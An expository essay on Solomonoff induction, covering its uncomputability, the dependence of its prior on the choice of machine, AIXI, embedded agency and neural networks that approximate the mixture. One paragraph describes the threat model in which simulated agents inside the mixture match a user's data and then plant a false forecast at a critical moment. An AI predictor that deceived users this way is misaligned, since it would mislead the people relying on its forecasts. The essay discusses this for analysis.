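The usual reply to worries about the choice of machine is that the differences between priors disappear as evidence accumulates. Neth's explanation is that any universal machine can run another machine's programs once it has a translator of some fixed length, so each prior gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it. A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962 then implies that each prior assigns probability 1 to their forecasts of the whole future converging. The theorem doesn't limit how long this takes, and it allows exceptions. Sterkenburg notes that for every pair of Solomonoff's priors, there are some sequences on which their predictions never converge.

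These priors also can't be computed. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the essential argument in 1963, in a criticism of Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. Putnam required that a universal method eventually detect every pattern a computer could generate and that a computer be able to carry it out, but no method can meet both requirements.

For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence, one bit at a time, that it predicts badly. If the predictor gives a 1 a probability of less than one half, we make the next bit a 1, and otherwise we make it a 0. The predictor never gives the actual bit a probability above one half, so it makes at least one bit of error at every step. But a program can generate the whole sequence by running the predictor and applying the same rule, and this program makes no error. The predictor's extra error relative to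 this program therefore grows without limit.

Laplace's rule, for example, starts by giving a 1 a probability of 1/2, so the first bit is 0. It then gives a 1 a probability of 1/3, so the second bit is 1. The probability returns to 1/2, so the third bit is 0, and the next probability is 2/5, so the fourth bit is 1. The sequence that defeats Laplace's rule is 010101 and so on forever, which is an easy pattern to notice.

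(If a computer can only approximate the probabilities, the argument still works. With estimates accurate to within 0.01, the predictor never gives more than 0.51 to what happens, which costs it at least 0.97 bits each time.)

Dominance means that no program can defeat Solomonoff's mixture this way, so the mixture is not computable. The proof doesn't use the difficulty of identifying programs that run forever. If the program that defeats a predictor is added to the predictor's mixture, another program will defeat the enlarged mixture.

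### Neth's dilemma

Defenders respond to the problem of computation by saying that people can use computable approximations. For example, one could run every program up to some length for a limited time. Neth argues that this answer undermines the reply about convergence.

A computable approximation gives probability zero to the infinite sequence built to defeat it, but a different approximation may give that sequence a positive probability. The two then disagree about what is possible, so the theorem that guaranteed convergence no longer applies. Neth cites a result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart showing that if one prior gives positive probability to an event that another rules out, the first must also give positive probability to the same evidence driving the two towards maximal disagreement.

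For example, suppose one forecaster is certain that a coin is fair, while another gives a 50% chance to its being fair and a 50% chance to its landing tails forever. If the coin lands tails every time, the second forecaster becomes nearly certain that it always will. The first still gives tails a 50% chance on each toss and gives an endless run of tails no chance.

Defenders therefore have to choose between relying on convergence, which commits them to priors that nobody can compute, and relying on approximations, under which the difference between a natural machine and a gruesome one may last forever. Even people who agree on a machine may disagree forever because they approximate it in different ways. One could admit only approximations that rule out the same sequences, but they would then all rule out some computable patterns before any data come in. That is a substantive assumption about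 the world, of the kind Solomonoff's prior was supposed to avoid.

A referee suggested to Neth that someone's real probabilities could be Solomonoff's, with the approximations serving only as tools for calculating and reporting them. Then it wouldn't matter if the approximations disagreed. Neth grants that this would solve the problem, but doubts that anyone can have an uncomputable prior. It seems plausible that a physical agent can only represent, and act on, a computable one. Neth leaves open what makes a prior somebody's own. But if all of a person's forecasts and decisions come from the approximation, it's hard to see what would make Solomonoff's prior theirs, though they could still admire it as a standard.

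### A prior relative to what one knows

Ebtekar and colleagues, who list Neth and Sterkenburg among the critics, concede that one can describe any prior as a preference for simplicity in some language, and they stop looking for an absolute kind of simplicity. They propose favouring whatever is accessible from a reasoner's "information vantage point", meaning everything the reasoner already has or can look up. For instance, one reader may need the whole play to specify the text of *Hamlet*, while another who has memorised it needs only the title.

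In their version, the universal machine can consult a store of background information, q. Their main theorem compares Solomonoff's mixture on this machine, M^q, with any rival predictor μ_p that has code p:

$$L(M^q,x)-L(\mu_p,x)\;\le\;\log_2\frac{M^{p,q}(x)}{M^q(x)}+c$$

Here L is the total error in bits on the data x, and c is a constant that depends only on the reference machine. M^{p,q} is the mixture on a machine that can read the rival's code as well as q. The logarithm is therefore the number of bits of error the reasoner would save by seeing the rival's code. A rival can win by a wide margin only if its code contains information about the data that the reasoner lacks, such as next year's sports results. A second theorem shows that no short procedure can reliably produce such a rival, even using random numbers.

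This is a better answer to the problem of language than Blaine's. If a reasoner has a more suitable language available, the store can include it, and using it takes only the few bits needed to point to it. But the prior then depends on what each person knows, so it isn't the same for everybody. The proof would also work for someone who started from a gruesome reference machine. The authors hope people can deal with this by agreeing on a reference machine that is easy to build from physics, which is close to Blaine's suggestion about machines with few parts. They also acknowledge that the mixture may predict badly, but claim that no realistic alternative would do much better.

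### Dominance without simplicity

The proof of that theorem relies on dominance, as the older bounds do. Sterkenburg had argued in March 2026 that the proven results in Solomonoff's theory come from dominance alone, and that it isn't clear what Occam's razor adds.

Part of the argument is that the link between probability and program length is optional. In the deterministic version of the rule, the coin flips are fair, so every six-bit input has a probability of 1/64. If the coin instead lands on 1 nine times out of ten, the input 111111 has a probability of about 0.53 and 000000 one in a million, though they are equally long. Yet Sterkenburg has shown that, across all suitable universal machines, biased flips generate the same set of priors as fair ones. So someone could use one of Solomonoff's priors without describing it as a reward for short programs.

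The mixture's guarantees of limited extra error and of convergence on a computable law that generates the data require only that the hypothesis in question have nonzero weight. If that weight is w, the extra error is at most −log₂ w bits. This limit depends on the hypothesis's length, L, only if we choose to set w to 2^−L.

A defender could correctly answer that the size of the bound matters and that Solomonoff's weights make it small for short programs. But this helps only if the programs that predict the world well are short in the chosen language, and that is itself an inductive assumption.

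Sterkenburg also asks why anyone who can accept an uncomputable rule should choose Solomonoff's. Mixing all the computable probability laws directly would be simpler, and the mixture would learn any computable pattern and give probabilities that add up to 1 without correction. Solomonoff's larger class includes hypotheses that a computer can only approximate from below. They were included so that the mixture would belong to the class it dominates, but it does so only for the probabilities of whole sequences. The forecast of the next bit is a ratio of two such probabilities, and successive estimates of a ratio can move away from the answer as well as towards it. A forecaster has to stop at some point and announce a number. If a computable procedure decides when to stop, the resulting predictor is computable, and Putnam's argument applies to it. Sterkenburg concludes that there can be no universal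 method of prediction.

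## Is it all of good reasoning, and does it guide the design of AI?

Late in the Arbital dialogue, Ashley accepts most of Blaine's case but suspects that something is missing. When Ashley thinks about Newton's gravity, or about Mom, it doesn't feel like adding a line to one enormous program. Explanations have parts that suggest other parts, so a picture of the world that includes a Mom might well include a Dad. Blaine answers that the mixture of programs already contains a copy of Ashley thinking this way. Ashley replies that the good reasoning then happens inside the programs, not in the rule that weighs them, just as natural selection produced human beings but population genetics doesn't explain how intelligence works.

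After a long pause, Blaine agrees that the rule "bootstraps to good epistemology", the art of forming accurate beliefs, but isn't all of it. Blaine's example of what it leaves out is the distinction between truths of logic and facts about the world. Blaine still thinks the rule contains a lot of good advice and that nobody has a better formal theory. Ashley doesn't dispute this and only wants to know where to look for an improvement.

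The concession matters because dominance, Blaine's main argument, concerns only how good the forecasts are. Someone who wanted to know what made one of the programs a good reasoner would have to examine the program itself.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, had made a similar argument before reading this part of the dialogue. Ngo wrote that an ideal Bayesian isn't thinking in any reasonable sense, because it simulates every logically possible universe. Its answers may match those of good thinking when computing power is infinite, but studying it won't necessarily teach anyone much about thinking. Ngo was more excited about studying how intelligence works in practice than about finding a better ideal.

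A commenter on Ngo's post went further, arguing that even on a computer that could do a googolplex of operations a second (a 1 followed by 10^100 zeros), nobody should run the naive rule, because known shortcuts would use the machine better and look more like intelligence. Yudkowsky called this false. He said that on a computer with a capacity of Graham's number, which is far larger than a googolplex, running every program up to some limit would give practically the same results as the ideal, unless the reasoner had to face rivals of equal size. The arithmetic supports Yudkowsky even on the smaller machine, which in one second could run every program of up to 10^100 bits for 10^(10^99) steps each. But no such computer will ever exist, and real ones can't do without the shortcuts. Readers in the same discussion suggested calling one method more intelligent than another if the other needs vastly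 more computing to match it. By that measure, running every program is one of the least intelligent methods that work.

### Wine, anvils and AIXI

Ashley also worries that Solomonoff induction places the reasoner outside the world. Its programs produce observations for a reasoner who is not part of them, much as Descartes pictured a soul watching the world on a screen. Ashley instead believes in a simple physical universe that includes Ashley. A person who drinks wine and then feels different can infer that emotions depend on something alcohol can physically affect. Ashley asks whether a Solomonoff reasoner could represent that thought, or predict that dropping an anvil on its own head would end its observations.

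Blaine again appeals to dominance. If modeling the reasoner as part of the universe improves forecasts, programs that do so will gain weight, and the rule won't keep making wrong predictions. This is a fair answer about the wine, provided the change of mood shows up somewhere in the data.

The anvil problem is harder. In the uncorrected mixture, a program that stops producing output could represent a world in which the observations end. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give this as the reason for letting the probabilities sum to less than one. But Blaine's formula divides by the remaining total, so it always treats another bit as certain to arrive. Sterkenburg doubts that the missing probability should represent an ending. If a binary sequence can encode anything, it could also encode the ending, perhaps as an endless run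 of zeros.

Blaine's reply fails once the forecasts guide actions. Ashley had noticed early on that what a robot's webcam shows depends on where the robot chooses to go, and the dialogue closes by handing this problem to AIXI, the ideal agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. At each step, AIXI takes an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward r. If it lives for m steps, its choice at step t is

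$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_t+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{p\,:\,U(p,\,a_1\ldots a_m)=e_1\ldots e_m}2^{-\mathrm{length}(p)}$$

The last sum adds the weights of every program p that would respond to the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$ with the percepts $e_1$ to $e_m$. The rest of the formula works backwards from the final step, as Shannon's chess machine did. It averages over the percepts that might follow each action and assumes that AIXI will always pick the best action.

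Dominance limits the errors in predicting data that actually arrive, but an agent also needs forecasts about actions it never takes, and no data correct those. In 2015, Jan Leike and Hutter gave an extreme example, choosing a universal machine on which AIXI starts out convinced that departing from a certain routine will end all reward forever. As long as the routine yields a little reward, AIXI never tests the belief. By contrast, Ashley's blind program, which always expected a 1, lost weight with every 0. Even where data would correct a forecast, an agent may not survive its first mistake, so a limit of 600 million bits of error doesn't protect it from a fatal one, such as letting an anvil fall on it.

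### Putting the agent inside the world

Wyeth and Hutter repeat a common comparison of AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't expect the game to reach into the player's head. The programs in the formula produce only percepts, and nothing in the world can rewrite the procedure that picks the actions. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that AIXI also can't consider a world that contains itself or another AIXI, because its hypotheses are computable worlds and AIXI isn't computable.

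Yudkowsky's colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute turned Ashley's worry into a research topic called embedded agency, the study of agents that are parts of the world they reason about. In related work in 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues developed logical induction, a computable method of giving probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Their work bears on the gap that Blaine conceded, because a reasoner with limited computing power is uncertain about logic as well as about the world. Ngo thought that logical induction faced an objection similar to the one against Solomonoff's rule.

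The most direct repair to AIXI is to let one mixture predict the actions as well as the percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent joint AIXI and examine it in a very simple world, where each percept just repeats the agent's last action. The standard mixture learns this world whatever the agent does, but for some sequences of actions the joint mixture never settles on predicting that the percept will repeat the action. Dominance limits only its total error on actions and percepts together, so a lower error on the actions can offset a higher error on the percepts.

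With Blaine's correction for lost probability, the joint mixture learns any deterministic computable world, whatever the actions. The division that hides the anvil therefore also fixes this failure, though Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the fix extends to worlds that involve chance. They also point out that the sequences of actions that cause the failure are uncomputable and that joint AIXI might never choose them.

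An older fix gives every program access to a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. Benja Fallenstein and colleagues used it in 2015 to build a version of AIXI that fits among its own hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, partly because an ordinary program can approximate one such oracle with answers that eventually settle. But the theory describes agents with unlimited computing power, so it's unclear how such an agent would treat an improvement to its own thinking.

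*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds on the same device. Each hypothesis is a whole universe that includes the agent, and the agent predicts its own actions as well as its percepts. A universe in which a drink changes the agent's later behaviour is then an ordinary hypothesis, which answers at least part of Ashley's complaint about the wine.

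A universe with two similar agents takes less code to describe than one with two unrelated agents, so this theory's preference for short programs makes each agent's choices evidence about what the other will do. Meulemans and colleagues apply this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. An agent playing against an exact copy of itself expects the copy to make the same choice, so it cooperates. This depends on evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news. Causal decision theorists reject that reasoning, because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's.

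*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) defines an embedded agent as one that a universal environment simulates step by step, and measures algorithmic complexity with that environment as the reference machine. This removes the arbitrary choice of machine, but only for a theorist describing the agent from outside. An agent that doesn't know what kind of world it lives in can't use the definition to set its own prior.

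Short programs might also contain agents, such as the civilisation that Blaine expected to outdo Tao. Blaine says it would need an incentive to forecast well. Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that such agents could be dangerous, and Mark Xu set out the argument at length in 2020. The inhabitants of a simple universe might work out that someone elsewhere relies on Solomonoff's mixture. They could make their universe's output match that person's data for years, then insert a false forecast when an important decision depended on it. Dominance wouldn't prevent this, since one false forecast might be enough. One reply is that such a program needs extra bits to pick out the inhabitants' output from everything else in their universe. It may therefore have less weight than a program that describes our physics and finds the observer directly. Nobody has shown which program is shorter.

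### Training networks to imitate the mixture

Blaine says that machine learning doesn't use Solomonoff induction because the method needs an infinitely fast computer and is harder to approximate than perfect chess. Researchers have since tried to approximate it less directly by training a neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers called parameters, on the output of a huge variety of other programs.

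An example shows why this might work. Suppose that half the training sequences come from a coin that always lands heads and half from a fair coin. Among sequences that begin with three heads, 17 in 18 continue with a fourth. A network that minimises its bits of error on this data will therefore learn to give heads a probability of 17/18. Bayes's rule gives the same figure, although nobody programmed the rule into the network or gave it a list of hypotheses. If the sequences instead come from random programs, with shorter programs appearing more often, the best possible forecasts are those of Solomonoff's mixture.

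Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues tried this in 2024, using random programs on a universal machine with limits on program length and running time. According to Young, the networks they trained that best predicted the programs' output were Transformers, the kind of network behind large language models. The Transformers did worse on sequences of unfamiliar length, and Tim Genewein and colleagues later attributed this to the way Transformers encode positions in a sequence. The experiment shows that a network can learn to predict a wide range of computable patterns, though the limits excluded most programs.

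Ashley's distinction between inner and outer reasoning applies to these networks too. The outer process adjusts the parameters over many training tasks. In the inner process, the parameters are then fixed, and the network works out each new task from its input sequence. Knowing that training minimises bits of error doesn't explain how the network does this.

It is also possible to come very close to the mixture on average and still fail badly on particular tasks. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, prove that

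$$S \le 1.1\left(\log_2\frac{1}{w}+\frac{\eta}{w}\right).$$

Here S is the network's total squared error on a task, w is the task's weight in the training mixture, and η is the number of bits by which the network's average total error exceeds the ideal. For the exact mixture, η is zero and only the logarithm remains. If a task has a weight of about one in a million and η is a thousandth of a bit, the logarithm is about 20, but η/w is about 1,000.

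Li and Teng show how a network that scores well on average can still make errors that large on rare tasks. If an opening has a one-in-a-million chance under the mixture, and the network then gives every bit a probability of one half for the next thousand bits, its average error rises by at most a thousandth of a bit. On a task that always begins with that opening, the network guesses blindly for a thousand bits, but the extra squared error, averaged over all tasks by weight, is at most about 0.7η.

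The bound is of limited use for approximating the full rule, because no computable predictor can stay within a finite gap of the complete mixture forever. If one did, its total error would be finite on every computable sequence, which Putnam's argument rules out. Real networks can come close only on sequences of limited length or with a restricted set of programs.

### Simplicity in ordinary networks

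Most networks train on ordinary data, so any preference for short programs has to come from somewhere else. *From AGI to ASI* describes training large language models on internet text as a limited approximation of universal compression. A forecast that gives an item probability p can be used to store that item in about −log₂ p bits, so lower prediction error means a smaller file. But this holds for every good predictor, so it doesn't show that language models favour short programs in particular.

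A 2025 study by Chris Mingard and colleagues offers more direct evidence. As Sterkenburg describes it, they set the parameters of a simple kind of neural network at random and looked at which Boolean function it computed, meaning which yes-or-no answer it gave to each combination of yes-or-no inputs. With seven inputs, for example, there are 128 combinations and 2^128 possible functions. If these functions were all equally likely, nearly every network would compute one that looked random.

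The study instead found that a function's probability was roughly proportional to 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the function's list of answers after compression with Lempel-Ziv, a standard file-compression method. A function that compresses to 20 fewer bits is therefore about a million times as likely. The result didn't depend much on how the researchers drew the random parameters.

Ebtekar and colleagues see findings like this as evidence that modern AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. They reject the common explanation that neural networks succeed because they can approximate any function, since histograms can do that too. They point instead to a proof by Gon Buzaglo and colleagues that a disproportionate share of a wide network's possible parameter settings compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute. Narrow networks can encode small circuits,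 which are related to short programs. But Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether this bias extends to short programs in general, or how much it matters for the training methods people use.

Young also cites a 2025 experiment by Jun Wan and Lingrui Mei, in which language models improved more from extra training on examples they had predicted badly than on ones they had predicted well. One would expect this from something like Solomonoff induction, but also from almost any other learner, since learners have more to gain from their mistakes.

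### What the ideal recommends

Solomonoff hoped the theory would serve as a "gold standard" for systems that learn from data. Sterkenburg replies that, for any computable prediction method, one can design a universal machine that runs only that method within certain limits on program length and running time. The method then counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction on that machine, and raising the limits leads to the full rule. Even Ashley's blind program would qualify, so we learn very little about a neural network by calling it an approximation.

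Sterkenburg thinks that advice to approximate the rule is nearly as empty. A designer can't use it to choose a machine or to work out which of two approximations will predict better in the near future. Every computable approximation also loses the guarantee of learning all computable patterns, which was the reason for admiring the rule. The advice then amounts roughly to considering as many hypotheses as possible. Sterkenburg would rather have designers ask what their system's inductive bias is and what kinds of data it suits. On this view, Mingard and colleagues found out something useful about one particular bias, and calling that bias a stand-in for the universal prior adds nothing.

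A defender could answer that approximation has a definite meaning once the machine and a set of limits are fixed. Li and Teng's η measures exactly how far a network falls short. But their results also depend on the choice of machine. If program lengths on two machines differ by at most c bits, switching from one machine's prior to the other's can multiply the effect of η by as much as 4^c. If c is only 50, that factor is about 10^30.

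They advise giving important but rare tasks a larger share of the training data. If a family of tasks makes up 1% of the data, the part of the bound that comes from imperfect training is proportional to 100η, however rare the family was before. This advice is useful, and the theory of mixtures helped to produce it. It is also advice about choosing an inductive bias, which is what Sterkenburg recommends. *From AGI to ASI* draws a broader lesson from AIXI, that a general agent needs planning and search on top of a good predictor, but the formula doesn't show how to do either with a feasible amount of computation.

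AI systems proved famous open theorems in 2026 without enumerating programs. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) explains that Transformers instead learn numerical representations of pieces of text and combine information from the surrounding context. So powerful reasoning doesn't require carrying out Solomonoff's procedure, though this doesn't show how closely the trained systems' forecasts resemble those of his mixture.
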